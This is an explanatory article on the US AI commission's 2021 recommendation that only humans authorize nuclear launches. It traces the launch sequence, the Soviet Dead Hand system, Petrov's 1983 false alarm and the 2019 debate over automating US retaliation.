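# The US AI Commission's 2021 Call to Keep Nuclear Launch Decisions in Human Hands

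## The commission and how a nuclear launch is ordered

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary US advisory body that worked from 2018 to 2021 on what artificial intelligence (AI) means for national security and defense. Its final report, published in March 2021, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and that it seek the same commitment from Russia and China. This was one of five recommendations in one of the report's sixteen chapters. What the recommendation means in practice depends on the launch procedure, because a nuclear launch involves many people and computers, and authorization is only one step.

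### A commission that could only advise

Congress created the commission in the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019*, the annual defense law, which took effect on August 13, 2018. Section 1051, *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, set up "an independent Commission" inside the executive branch to review advances in AI and related technologies. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, quotes two parts of the mandate. In the broader part, Congress told the commission to consider how to advance AI for the country's security and defense needs. In the narrower part, it told the commission to study the risks of military AI, at home and abroad, including the law of war and "escalation dynamics", meaning the ways in which a conflict grows more violent than either side intended. The nuclear recommendation belongs to the narrower part.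 Most of the commission's work encouraged the armed forces to adopt AI faster, which made the recommendation hard to dismiss as hostility to the technology.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive and chairman of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. According to the commission's list of its fifteen members, six congressional committees nominated two members each, and the secretaries of defense and commerce nominated the other three. Several members ran or advised large technology firms. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* names Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist; Andrew Moore, the head of Google Cloud AI; and Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business. Others came from universities,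 research laboratories and government. The commissioners approved the final report unanimously, as Datanami (2021) reported, and sent it to Congress and the president on March 1, 2021.

The commission's recommendations were not binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) defines a congressional commission as a temporary, independent body that advises or commemorates. *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021), submitted to two House subcommittees, describes the commission's task as examining what AI implied for national security and "to make recommendations for government action and reform". The commission's unusual legal status was contested in court after the privacy group EPIC sued over closed meetings and withheld records. The court first held that the commission was an "agency" under the freedom of information law. In June 2020,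 according to Lawfare, it ruled that the open-meetings law for advisory committees also applied.

The commissioners drafted bills and executive orders to carry out their proposals. ExecutiveGov reported that, by the commission's own count, Congress put more than 19 of its recommendations into the defense law for fiscal year 2021. The commission dissolved on October 1, 2021, so any recommendation not yet adopted needed someone else to push for it.

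### From warning to launch order

Only the president can order US nuclear employment, the official term for using nuclear weapons in war. This power is called "sole authority". The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* dates its first codification to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, a paper that left the decision to "the Chief Executive". The federation traces the power largely to policy tradition, whereas the Congressional Research Service calls it inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that President Truman put the practice into effect to limit the scope of his generals.

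Nuclear command and control supports the president. It consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack, decide how to respond, and send or stop a launch order. Its designers planned for a missile attack on the United States, in which the sequence would run roughly as follows.

1. Sensors detect a launch. Satellites and radars pick up the missiles, and computers turn the readings into a warning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives the official standard: the warning must be "unambiguous, reliable, accurate, timely, survivable, and enduring". Software has worked at this step for decades, and the commission wanted more of it here. A footnote in the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* endorses AI for early warning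 and for combining several sensors to check what a single one reports. Dumbacher is warier, and points out how hard it is to produce good data for training an early-warning model.

2. Officers assess the warning. Military and intelligence staff have a few minutes to check it against other sources. AI could help merge the data. Dumbacher expects most of the current modernization of US nuclear systems to replace analog equipment with digital, without much machine learning, but she lists intelligence data among the likely exceptions. She also locates the main danger here, in false information that AI feeds into the system.

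3. The president confers with advisers. An emergency conference connects the president with the defense secretary and the top military commanders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who describe the attack and explain the options. The options come from a book of prepared war plans; if time allows, US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, can draw up another. Software that gathers or interprets information for the person who decides, or proposes options to them, goes by the name of decision support. Planning tools of this kind are another place where Dumbacher thinks AI is likely to enter.

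4. The president decides and gives the order. This is the step that "authorize" names: it makes nuclear employment lawful and permits crews to carry it out. Under US policy no software may take this step. No other official has a vote in it either. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command for a launch.

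5. Officers authenticate the order. The president reads out codes from a card, the "biscuit", and communicates through the "football", the satchel that a military aide always keeps nearby. A computer can verify a code perfectly well. The code shows who is speaking, and has no bearing on whether the decision is a good one.

6. Crews execute. Strategic Command passes the order on, and crews in missile silos, submarines and bombers prepare and launch the weapons. Permissive action links, special locks that date from the 1960s, block any use without authorization, so automation already guards this step. The crews must obey a lawful order. According to the Congressional Research Service, doubts about an order's legality would more probably lead to consultation and changes than to a refusal.

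The first two steps do not apply if the United States strikes first. No law forbids a first strike, and the president could then take days to decide.

A process has "a human in the loop" if it cannot go on to its next critical step until a person acts. The American launch sequence has people at every stage, but a promise to keep authorization in human hands covers only the fourth. A president could keep that promise and still order a launch because of a warning that no person had properly checked. Supporters deliberately limited the promise to authorization. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, objects to treating the commission's advice as a ban on AI anywhere in nuclear command, control and communications. He expects AI to be hugely useful in warning and detection, and wants only the launch decision reserved for the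 president.

### Why anyone would hand the order to a machine

Delegation to a machine means letting an automated system order a launch without a further human decision. The reasons for considering this, though it sounds mad, are fairly ordinary.

Time pressure is the obvious reason to consider automating the launch decision. A long-range missile from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that time. Every step before a launch has to fit within this window if the president wants to fire before the warheads land. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates that leave the president less than 10 minutes to take in the facts and decide. A machine could decide in seconds. But the deadline applies only if the president insists on launching before impact. US submarines might well survive an attack, and Dumbacher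 notes that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. Analysts disagree about keeping that option. Some think it invites a war by mistake, while others answer that having both a prompt and a delayed response improves deterrence and leaves the president free to wait.

A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has a stronger reason to automate retaliation. If a surprise attack could kill everyone able to order a launch and cut their communications within minutes, an enemy might gamble on escaping retaliation. A device that can launch without a living leader removes that chance of escape. The commission's chapter mentions another motive in a footnote: some leaders may trust machines more than their own subordinates to carry out a launch order.

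Soviet leaders felt the second fear strongly. A Soviet insider named Surikov told an American in an interview that truly knowledgeable leaders did not believe their systems could survive an attack and respond effectively. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, has released the interview. Other documents it released (National Security Archive, 2018) show that from 1981 the KGB treated detecting preparations for a Western nuclear strike as its "main objective".

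The Soviet answer was Perimeter, better known as Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985 according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*. The journalist Nicholas Thompson gives the most detailed public account in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). He writes that the system lay semi-dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If the sensors indicated a strike, the system checked whether its links to the General Staff's war room still worked, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which retells Thompson's account. If they did, and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, it shut down. If the links were dead, it transferred launch authority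 to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, possibly a very junior officer. That person could launch command missiles, which would fly high over the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles.

On Thompson's account, a person still made the last decision, though a machine determined when that person got the power to make it. RAND, the US research organization, instead describes an automated system that allows a launch "without oversight or real-time commands from national leadership". Part of the disagreement may be verbal, since a lieutenant in a bunker is not part of the national leadership. But "without oversight" is hard to reconcile with a duty officer who can refuse. The two accounts could be reconciled if, as a speaker quoted by Daily Kos (2009) says, Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic version, the real Dead Hand, then judged it too risky to trust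 computers with the decision and put men in the bunker as a "human firewall". That testimony is second-hand, and Thompson's version relies on Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel. Perimeter's purpose and chain of checks are reasonably well documented. The bunker crew probably existed, but whether the system ever had a mode that bypassed the crew is unresolved.

Yarynich thought well of the machine. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he told Thompson, in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*. A leader who sees an uncertain warning has less reason to fire at once if he knows that retaliation will follow even if the attack is real and kills him. Partial delegation might therefore have given the Soviet leadership more time to decide, but it would have required them to trust the sensors and a stranger in a bunker.

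The risk of trusting the sensors had become clear two years before Perimeter entered service. Imbrie and Buchanan, in *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, describe how Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet warning bunker in the fall of 1983 when sirens sounded and a screen flashed "launch". The system reported one incoming missile, then two more, then another two. Petrov was unsure whether this was an error and did not respond immediately, then correctly reported a false alarm. Some of his superiors were not inclined to assume that. National Security Archive documents show that senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike under the cover of NATO exercises that same fall. Podvig (2025) notes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the Soviet arsenal at its peak had thousands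 of warheads on alert, ready for use at short notice.

Petrov's job was to assess warnings, the second step in the sequence above. He had no power to authorize a launch, though people often cite him as proof that a human must make that decision. Nobody knows what the leadership would have done with a confirmed alert. His doubt mattered because it came before the launch decision, at a point that a promise about authorization does not cover. Another officer might have believed the screen, since people tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it, which psychologists call automation bias.

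### Saying it in public

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret throughout the Cold War. The speaker on Daily Kos calls this a dangerous mistake, because a guarantee of retaliation cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it. A government's declaratory policy is what it says publicly about when and how it would use nuclear weapons. China, for example, officially says it will never use them first. The United States has always declined to say that, and leaves adversaries guessing about what would trigger a nuclear response. Such statements do not change a country's nuclear forces, and a government can break them, but they matter because other governments plan around them.

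The United States sets out its declaratory policy mainly in the Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic Defense Department document that covers nuclear policy, strategy and forces. The review is official policy but not law, and a new administration can replace it. The commission asked for its statement about human authorization to appear in the next edition. In March 2021 the Biden administration was two months old and had not yet written that edition.

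## How the recommendation arose, 2018 to January 2021

The commission asked the government to state publicly its existing rule that a person must order a nuclear launch. The commissioners' reasons are fairly easy to explain, but it is much harder to find out whose idea it was. In 2019, defense writers had argued over whether the United States should build its own Dead Hand. Arms control experts took their worries to the commission in November 2020. Two months later, the recommendation appeared in a draft report, in nearly its final wording and not attributed to anyone.

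An early worry was that commanders might place too much trust in advice from AI systems, even if those systems had no power to launch weapons. Klare (2020), in *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, quotes a 2018 RAND study in which researchers expected commanders to treat an AI system's suggestions as "on a par with or better than those of human advisers". The researchers called this trust potentially unjustified.

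### The case for an American Dead Hand

Automating the launch order itself came up for debate in the summer of 2019. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States might need an automated system able to respond to a nuclear attack. The article appeared on War on the Rocks, a website for defense specialists, and its title uses the nickname of Perimeter, the Soviet system.

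Lowther and McGiffin start their argument from the shrinking time available to respond to a nuclear attack. They quote a RAND engineer who says a hypersonic cruise missile, which can fly at about five times the speed of sound, would take perhaps six minutes from launch to impact. Other new cruise missiles fly low and by roundabout routes, so radars may detect them late or not at all. A president might then have no time to learn of an attack, choose a response and send the order, and an enemy who knew this might be tempted to launch one.

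They see drawbacks in each alternative. The United States could prepare to absorb a first strike and then retaliate, for instance by moving its land-based missiles from silos to roads and railways. That would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans, possibly including the leadership. It could instead attack first, on intelligence that an enemy was preparing to strike, which they call antithetical to American values. Or it could station nuclear missiles close to its rivals, so that those countries face the same short deadline and agree to negotiate. But if even one of them refused, such as China, the result would be an arms race.

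The remaining option is a command system based on AI. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The software would detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin stress that this would go further than Perimeter, because the American system would assess the incoming attack itself.

The human decision in this scheme comes far too early. The president approves the responses before there is an attack to assess, and software later judges whether an attack is real and whether it is the kind the president had in mind. A supporter could plausibly claim that a human had authorized every launch, so a promise of human authorization guarantees little unless it specifies when the human has to decide.

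For support, Lowther and McGiffin quote Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), who wrote that AI could help in all aspects of the nuclear enterprise. His examples are much more modest than their proposal, and none involves a machine choosing a response. Machine learning could improve early-warning sensors, help human analysts cross-check intelligence, protect command networks from cyberattack and strengthen non-nuclear defenses.

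The article is also more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin point out that a program mastered Go by playing it over and over, and that nobody can practise nuclear war that way. They concede that AI's "failures are numerous", and they take seriously the experts who fear that designers will lose control of what they build. They write that they care less about which option Washington picks than about getting it to stop pretending that the current modernization plan deals with the shrinking deadline. Two weeks later, Field (2019) wrote in *Strangelove redux*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that the pair wanted to give AI control over the launch button. That describes the mechanism fairly but leaves out their reservations. Five years later, they renewed their case in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, and pointed to China's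 nuclear expansion, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and North Korea's growing arsenal.

### The replies

Luke O'Brien, an analyst and historian of weapons of mass destruction, answered within a month in *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019). He argues that the new Russian weapons don't change much. The Avangard, a glider launched on a long-range missile, is harder to track than an ordinary warhead but slower over a long flight, so it gives leaders more warning time. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, might destroy a port but could not reach an inland target such as an air base in Nebraska. Submarines armed with cruise missiles could threaten Washington, but that has been true for decades. He thinks Russia built the new weapons to get past American missile defenses, as President Putin has openly said.

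O'Brien then asks whether the machine would work even if he were wrong about all this. Before a crisis, an enemy has good reason to feed American sensors false data. Once fighting starts, the sensors and the networks behind them become targets. In Go, a player's intentions may be unclear but the positions of the stones are always known, whereas a command system under attack may have false or incomplete data. Its designers could make it tolerate missing or contradictory data, but O'Brien doubts that it would then guard against surprise any better than the humans it replaced. This is a stronger objection to the proposal than the argument about Russian hardware, because it would still apply if the military balance really changed.

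His remedies are deliberately mundane. He suggests mobile command posts, spare infrastructure, mid-air refueling for the president's plane, and a "Letter of Last Resort" aboard each missile submarine. The letter would hold instructions for a captain who has lost contact with the government. Like an automated system, it would contain a decision made in advance, but a captain rather than a program would have to judge whether the time had come to act on it.

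O'Brien does not object to using AI in intelligence work. In 1962 American analysts had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the Aleksandrovsk, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. They did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had passed, and in the meantime US commanders had been planning to bomb and invade the island. Software that connected such evidence in time would have been extremely useful. "AI should be a decision-aid, not the decision-maker itself," he concludes, a position close to the one the commission would later take.

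In November 2019 Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener complained on War on the Rocks that the public debate tended toward "Terminator GIFs and exasperated tweets". The Institute for Security and Technology describes their article as a case for a nuanced look at AI in nuclear command. According to a commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank, the Dead Hand article "resurrected the debate". The Dead Hand article also made delegation to a machine a concrete proposal that American officials might have to answer.

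Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was bringing AI into a wide range of non-nuclear military work. At a Georgetown University conference in September 2019, he told the audience that they would find no stronger supporter of AI in the Defense Department. But Klare reports that he then said "there is one area where I pause", and named nuclear command and control. He had read the article's claim that America needed such a system, and said "my immediate answer is, 'No. We do not.'"

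Shanahan spoke of pausing, which is weaker than refusing permanently. Part of his reason was "the immaturity of technology today", which might no longer apply as the technology improved, but he also spoke of "the ultimate human decision", a reason that would hold however good the technology became. His hesitation covered nuclear command and control as a whole, which includes much more than the launch order.

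Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association in April 2020, worried about the use of machines in the steps leading up to a launch decision. He thought humans might well keep the final say while machines assessed the enemy's intentions and narrowed down the responses. The Pentagon had asked for $7 billion for one year to modernize nuclear command, control and communications, and the Congressional Budget Office expected the work to cost $77 billion over ten years. Klare pointed to a Pentagon project to connect the sensors and units of all the armed services. General John Hyten, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had said that this project and nuclear command were "intertwined". Klare concluded that software monitoring a conventional battle could end up influencing nuclear warnings.

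Klare gave several reasons to distrust automation. Apart from the two bombs dropped on Japan, there has been no nuclear war, so programmers have no real examples to train a system on, and war games cannot reliably predict how leaders will behave. Skilled opponents can fool the algorithms. A machine may not be able to tell an ordinary rotation of troops from preparations for an attack. If several countries automate in secret, their systems might react to one another's precautions until both sides launch, causing a "flash war" like the stock market's flash crashes. Klare wanted more oversight from Congress and consultations among the three big nuclear powers. He insisted that humans keep ultimate control but did not propose that governments publicly promise this.

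### What the commission published before the draft

The commission worked throughout this argument but for a long time published little about it. It sent Congress an interim report in November 2019. *Artificial Intel* (2019), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists the report's main lines of effort, including research funding, national security applications, recruitment and protecting America's technical lead. The commissioners did not yet have a common view on autonomous weapons and wrote that they wanted to "hear from different sides of the issue before attempting to reach consensus judgments".

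That quotation survives in a submission that three research groups sent the commission in September 2020. In *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Future of Life Institute and Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence warned that an AI failure in nuclear command, by accident or sabotage, could endanger national security. They advised starting with modest uses, such as software that detects abnormal behavior in a system and alerts staff. They also warned of flash wars and asked for an executive order on autonomous weapons that would address nuclear destabilization among other risks. If the commissioners could not agree on the subject, the groups wanted them to publish their disagreements. The commission's later nuclear recommendation covered some of the same ground, but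 it concerned a sentence in the Nuclear Posture Review rather than an executive order on autonomous weapons.

The commission's large 2020 volume, *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations*, has parts on research, national security missions, talent, technological advantages, and global cooperation and ethics. None of the parts' titles mentions nuclear weapons, though the text could still include a remark on launch authority. The draft final report of January 2021 is the earliest commission text that certainly contains the recommendation.

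### The meeting of November 24, 2020

Outsiders suggested something like the recommendation to the commission on one documented occasion, between that volume and the draft. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) describes an informal dialogue between arms control experts and commission representatives that the Arms Control Association organized on November 24, 2020.

The experts argued that commanders who rely heavily on AI in the heat of battle may escalate too quickly. If both sides rely on it, the fighting can move too fast for anyone to understand it and step in, and nuclear weapons may be used early and unintentionally. The experts therefore asked that humans keep control of all decisions involving nuclear weapons. They also wanted automated "tripwires" in command systems to block any escalation that no human had approved. Since Chinese and Russian systems could fail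 in the same way, they wanted Washington to raise the danger in its strategic talks with Moscow and to open similar talks with Beijing.

Klare writes that the commission took up all of these recommendations "in one form or another". He was writing for the organization that hosted the meeting, which had an interest in believing it had been persuasive. The commission's text gives his claim some support, because the January draft includes human authorization, the talks with Russia and China, and "automated escalation tripwires". A match on all of these within about two months is hard to attribute to chance. Calls for human control of nuclear weapons were common enough by 2020 that the commission could have taken that idea from many sources, but the tripwires are more distinctive.

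The nuclear recommendation matches the experts' request least closely. Human control over *all* decisions involving nuclear weapons would cover alert levels, the movement of forces and perhaps the assessment of a warning, while the commission's sentence covers only authorization. Klare's account of the meeting also includes no request for a public declaration or for a place in the Nuclear Posture Review. The experts may have convinced the commission that the danger deserved a recommendation and left its form to others, or the staff may already have had a draft and learned in November that outsiders would welcome it.

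A longer article, Klare (2020), *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, appeared within weeks of the meeting and shows how arms control specialists were thinking. It is mostly about the risk that a government mistakes a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one. Drone swarms, hypersonic missiles or hackers might knock out a command post that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim might launch its nuclear weapons for fear of losing them. AI advisers could make matters worse by proposing extreme responses to ambiguous signals.

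Klare doubted that Washington, Moscow and Beijing could agree on formal limits any time soon. He proposed starting with unofficial meetings of experts, followed by official talks on strategic stability, then steps that each state would take alone in the hope that its rivals would follow, and finally binding agreements. The commission reasoned in much the same way when it suggested that an American statement could encourage other states to make equivalent pledges. However, Klare's examples of steps to take alone were different, and included safeguards against reckless cyber operations and stricter rules for military AI.

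He also relays James Acton's defense of promises that inspectors cannot check. Acton, a nuclear policy analyst, had suggested that the nuclear powers pledge not to hack one another's nuclear command systems. He granted that such a pledge "would not be verifiable in the traditional sense", but argued that it would be enforceable because each state could detect an intrusion and retaliate. The commission likewise endorsed a promise it admitted nobody could verify, but Acton's argument does not apply to that promise. Although a government may notice a hacker in its own network, it has no comparable way to notice that a rival has let software order a launch.

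### The January draft

The commission released its draft for public comment in January 2021. Klare dates the release to the beginning of the month, but one version cites web pages last opened on January 15, so the staff were still working on the text mid-month. The commissioners discussed the draft in public on January 25 and 26. *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (Dastin and Dave, 2021), a Reuters report, led with the advice that the United States should not agree to ban autonomous weapons. Robert Work, the vice chairman, defended this advice by saying that such weapons should make fewer mistakes than people.

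The commissioners, who had lacked a consensus on autonomous weapons in 2019, had now reached one. They rejected a global ban but left room for other agreements to reduce strategic risks. The call for a public statement on nuclear launch is the first recommendation that follows. Its position may mean that the commissioners, having rejected the treaty campaigners wanted, wished to name one kind of delegation they would rule out themselves, but this is a guess based only on the order of the text.

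The draft introduces "four recommendations" on strategic risk but lists five, a small sign of haste. Someone may have added one late or miscounted, and nothing shows whether the nuclear recommendation was a late addition. The final chapter of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gives the correct number.

The nuclear text was largely settled in the January draft, before the public meeting, and the comments that followed did not change it. In that draft, the commission already asked the government to affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", to write this into the next Nuclear Posture Review, and to seek the same from Russia and China. It also conceded that nobody could verify such promises and included the footnote in favor of AI for early warning. By March, the editors had only removed a comma and corrected a verb in the recommendation's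 own paragraphs, but they had changed more of the surrounding text. They added "currently" to the statement that a treaty against autonomous weapons was not in the American interest. The proposed dialogue with China became a "meaningful" one that would include military, diplomatic and security officials. The commissioners also added a chart pairing each recommendation with the risk it was supposed to reduce.

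### Who proposed it

The commission's footnotes reveal little about where the nuclear recommendation came from. The commission cites a Pentagon handbook for the existing rule that a launch needs the president's explicit authorization, and a magazine article on Perimeter. It does not cite the RAND study or SIPRI there, and it does not mention the Dead Hand article or Shanahan's reply. The staff probably knew the 2019 argument, which was hard to miss in their line of work, but only resemblance and timing connect it to the recommendation.

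The Center for a New American Security is a closer connection. In January 2021 it published a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre on AI and confidence-building measures, which are practical steps rivals take to lower the risk of misunderstanding each other. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence cites the paper in the same chapter, and already did so in the draft, but for a different proposal, an agreement on the behavior of autonomous military systems modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. The chapter also cites Scharre's book on autonomous weapons twice. Work, who had once run the center, said at an event there in January 2020 that hiring Scharre was one of the smartest things he had done as its chief executive (transcribed in CNAS 2020), so he very likely knew Scharre's views already. This evidence shows that the commission read Horowitz and Scharre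 and borrowed at least one idea from them, but not that either of them suggested the nuclear pledge.

The draft reports that Chinese representatives in Track II dialogues, unofficial talks between experts, had been "hesitant" to say that China would make an equivalent commitment. Because they were hesitant about the idea, some version of the matching pledge had probably come up in unofficial US-Chinese talks before the commission put it in the draft. Brookings (2025) reports that American and Chinese experts in one such dialogue agreed on keeping humans in control of launch decisions. Those may not be the talks the commission meant, and the agreement may have come after the draft.

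Recollections from inside the government do not establish who proposed the recommendation. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist, discussed its history on ChinaTalk in March 2026. He credited the commission with the recommendation and said that in mid-2021, when he was at the White House, he suggested that the government make such a statement. He did not say who proposed the commission's text, nor did he describe himself there as a member of its staff. His account begins after the final report came out, so it is evidence only of how the recommendation entered policy.

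The draft, the final chapter and Klare's account of the November meeting do not name a proposer either. NSCAI says it released more than 2,500 pages in response to freedom of information requests, posted more than 700 pages of drafts for public comment and withheld classified material. If anyone wrote a staff memo proposing the sentence, it could be in either the released or the classified papers.

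## What the March 2021 report asked for

The recommendation takes up about a page of the final report's fourth chapter, which is mostly about autonomous weapons. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted the US government to issue "a clear, public statement" that only humans may authorize a nuclear launch, and to include it in the next Nuclear Posture Review. The commission also wanted the government to "actively press" Russia, China and the other nuclear-armed states to issue similar statements.

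### Clause by clause

The proposed statement would bar "an AI-enabled or autonomous system" from making the launch decision. The words "or autonomous" are useful because a launch system can be automatic without containing any AI. Perimeter, the Soviet Dead Hand, worked through a fixed series of checks, so a pledge about AI alone might not have covered it. The statement is less precise about the human who decides. Its wording fits a president deciding during an attack, but also Perimeter's duty officer, or a president who approved a response months earlier, as in Lowther and McGiffin's scheme.

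The commission said the statement would "cement and highlight existing U.S. policy". Its evidence for that policy is one sentence from the Pentagon's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020*, cited in a footnote, which requires the president's "explicit authorization" for the use of nuclear weapons. The sentence does not mention machines. The commission's inference that it excludes them is natural, since the president is a person, but the Congressional Research Service (2020) notes that the president could delegate the authority to others in the chain of command, an option that seemed necessary during the Cold War. A further rule would be needed to prevent delegation to a computer, and the handbook sentence contains none. The statement would therefore have added to US policy, although the commission presented it as a restatement. BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*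 obscured this addition by reporting only that a launch should still need the president's explicit authorization.

In another footnote, the commission wrote that AI "should assist" in some parts of nuclear command and control, such as early warning, launch detection and merging data from several sensors. It hoped that this might eliminate false alarms like the one Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983. These uses are examples, so others are possible, and the commission excluded AI only from the authorization step.

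The commission asked for the next Nuclear Posture Review to affirm that humans must make nuclear launch decisions. The request was modest, since it set no specific date and did not call for a law to back it up.

The request to other countries was more aggressive. Its heading names only Russia and China, but the text extends it to every state with nuclear weapons. The Cipher Brief noted that this included Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. If neither Russia nor China agreed, the United States was to "mount a strong international pressure campaign" condemning their decision. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence did not say what should happen if only one of them agreed. Its online summary of the chapter sounded friendlier because it left out the pressure campaign and the remarks about Dead Hand and China's hesitation.

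In a third footnote, the commission conceded that the promise might fail with some governments. It hoped that countries would feel less need to automate launches if they trusted their rivals not to do so. But a promise from abroad would not reassure a leader who delegates because he trusts machines more than his own officers. A political agreement was unlikely to help in such cases, the commission wrote, but merely offering one would show that other nations were behaving irresponsibly. The offer was therefore also meant to embarrass any country that refused it.

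### Who was supposed to act

Fifteen of the report's sixteen chapters come with a "Blueprint for Action". NSCAI describes them as concrete steps for departments and agencies, with draft laws and executive orders to help the president and Congress. The official list, NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints*, has no blueprint for Chapter 4. The commission explained that the chapter's topic was so important that it had put the specific actions in the chapter itself.

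For the nuclear recommendation, though, the chapter says little about who should act. It says that "the United States" should make the statement and press Russia and China. The Defense Department would have to write the sentence into its own review, but the commission did not say who should approach the two governments or run a pressure campaign. The BBC reported that the White House should press them, which is a reasonable guess but not in the text.

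The commission was more specific about the four companion recommendations. It wanted the State and Defense departments to discuss AI's effect on crises in their existing strategic talks with Russia, and to set up similar talks with China, which had resisted them for nearly a decade. The talks might eventually produce an agreement on the tripwires that arms control experts had proposed in November 2020. The commission wanted the tripwires to cover the use of nuclear weapons, so that the systems themselves could enforce the promise to leave launch decisions to humans.

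The commission recommended that the United States and its allies develop standards for building, testing and using autonomous weapons. It wanted a Defense Department group on the law of war to review new technology, and a new committee of senior defense and intelligence officials to advise on policy. It also asked the Defense and Energy departments to work on ways to verify future arms control agreements. One possibility was that weapons would keep records of their operation, which inspectors could authenticate and spot-check.

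The same two departments would also fund research on ways to prevent the spread of autonomous weapons, such as features that stop unauthorized users from operating or reprogramming them. The precedent was the permissive action link, which the United States shared with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. The commission was not sure that an equivalent existed for AI.

### Why the line fell at nuclear weapons

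These recommendations follow four judgments that are mostly favorable to autonomous weapons. The commission first judged that such weapons can comply with the law of war if they are properly designed and tested and a human authorizes their use. After that, a machine may complete later steps of the attack alone. The number of steps depends on the circumstances. A weapon operating for a long time in a city may need fresh approval more often than one underwater or in space. The commission thought that requiring approval for every step could lead commanders to use unguided weapons that kill more civilians.

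The commission also judged that existing Pentagon procedures were good enough to keep unsafe weapons out of service. A 2012 directive requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon with lethal capabilities before development begins and again before the armed forces receive it. The commission saw little evidence that rival countries had equally rigorous procedures. It cited Russian ground vehicles that performed poorly in Syria and Chinese exports of drones that their maker advertised as capable of autonomous lethal strikes.

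Finally, the commission rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons. Governments had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. To verify a ban, foreign inspectors would need access at short notice to the code inside weapons, which no military was likely to allow. The commission expected Russian and Chinese commitments to be "empty ones", so a treaty would mainly restrain countries that obey the law. It could also split American alliances if some allies joined and the United States did not.

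The commission does not directly explain why nuclear authorization should be the exception, but the chapter suggests some reasons. The main humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons is better aim. The commission cites a study in which mistaken identification accounted for about half of the incidents in Afghanistan where US forces caused civilian casualties. Better target recognition does not help a president decide whether to start a nuclear war. A ban on autonomous weapons might also constrain capabilities the United States already had, while the nuclear statement did not require it to give up anything it wanted. Authorizing a nuclear strike is also easier to define than an autonomous weapon.

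The commission counted the lack of verification against a treaty on autonomous weapons but accepted the same lack in the nuclear pledge, so verification does not explain why it treated the two differently. It also never explained why Moscow and Beijing would keep a nuclear promise if their word on autonomous weapons could not be trusted. Perhaps it thought that Washington would lose little if they broke the pledge, because Washington intended to keep humans in control of its own nuclear launches anyway.

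### Five systems put to the test

Five imaginary systems, placed at different points in the launch sequence, show how much the commission's rule would cover.

An automatic retaliation system launches when its sensors detect nuclear explosions and it has lost contact with the country's leaders. The recommendation forbids such a system if no person takes part in the launch. This applies even if the system is considered defensive, as War on the Rocks says of Dead Hand, because the commission made no exception for defense.

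But suppose the president switches the system on during a crisis and is then killed. The wording leaves unclear whether the system may launch. The president has explicitly authorized something, and elsewhere in the chapter the commission lets machines finish an attack that a human has approved. Still, the commission probably did not mean to allow this, since it describes Dead Hand as a system that automated launch authorization, even though on Nicholas Thompson's account a high official first had to activate it. If the machine instead hands authority to a duty officer, under a delegation the president made in advance, and the officer authorizes the launch, the recommendation permits it. Thompson says Perimeter worked roughly this way, so a literal reader could find the Soviet system compatible with a pledge that the commission partly justified by pointing to it.

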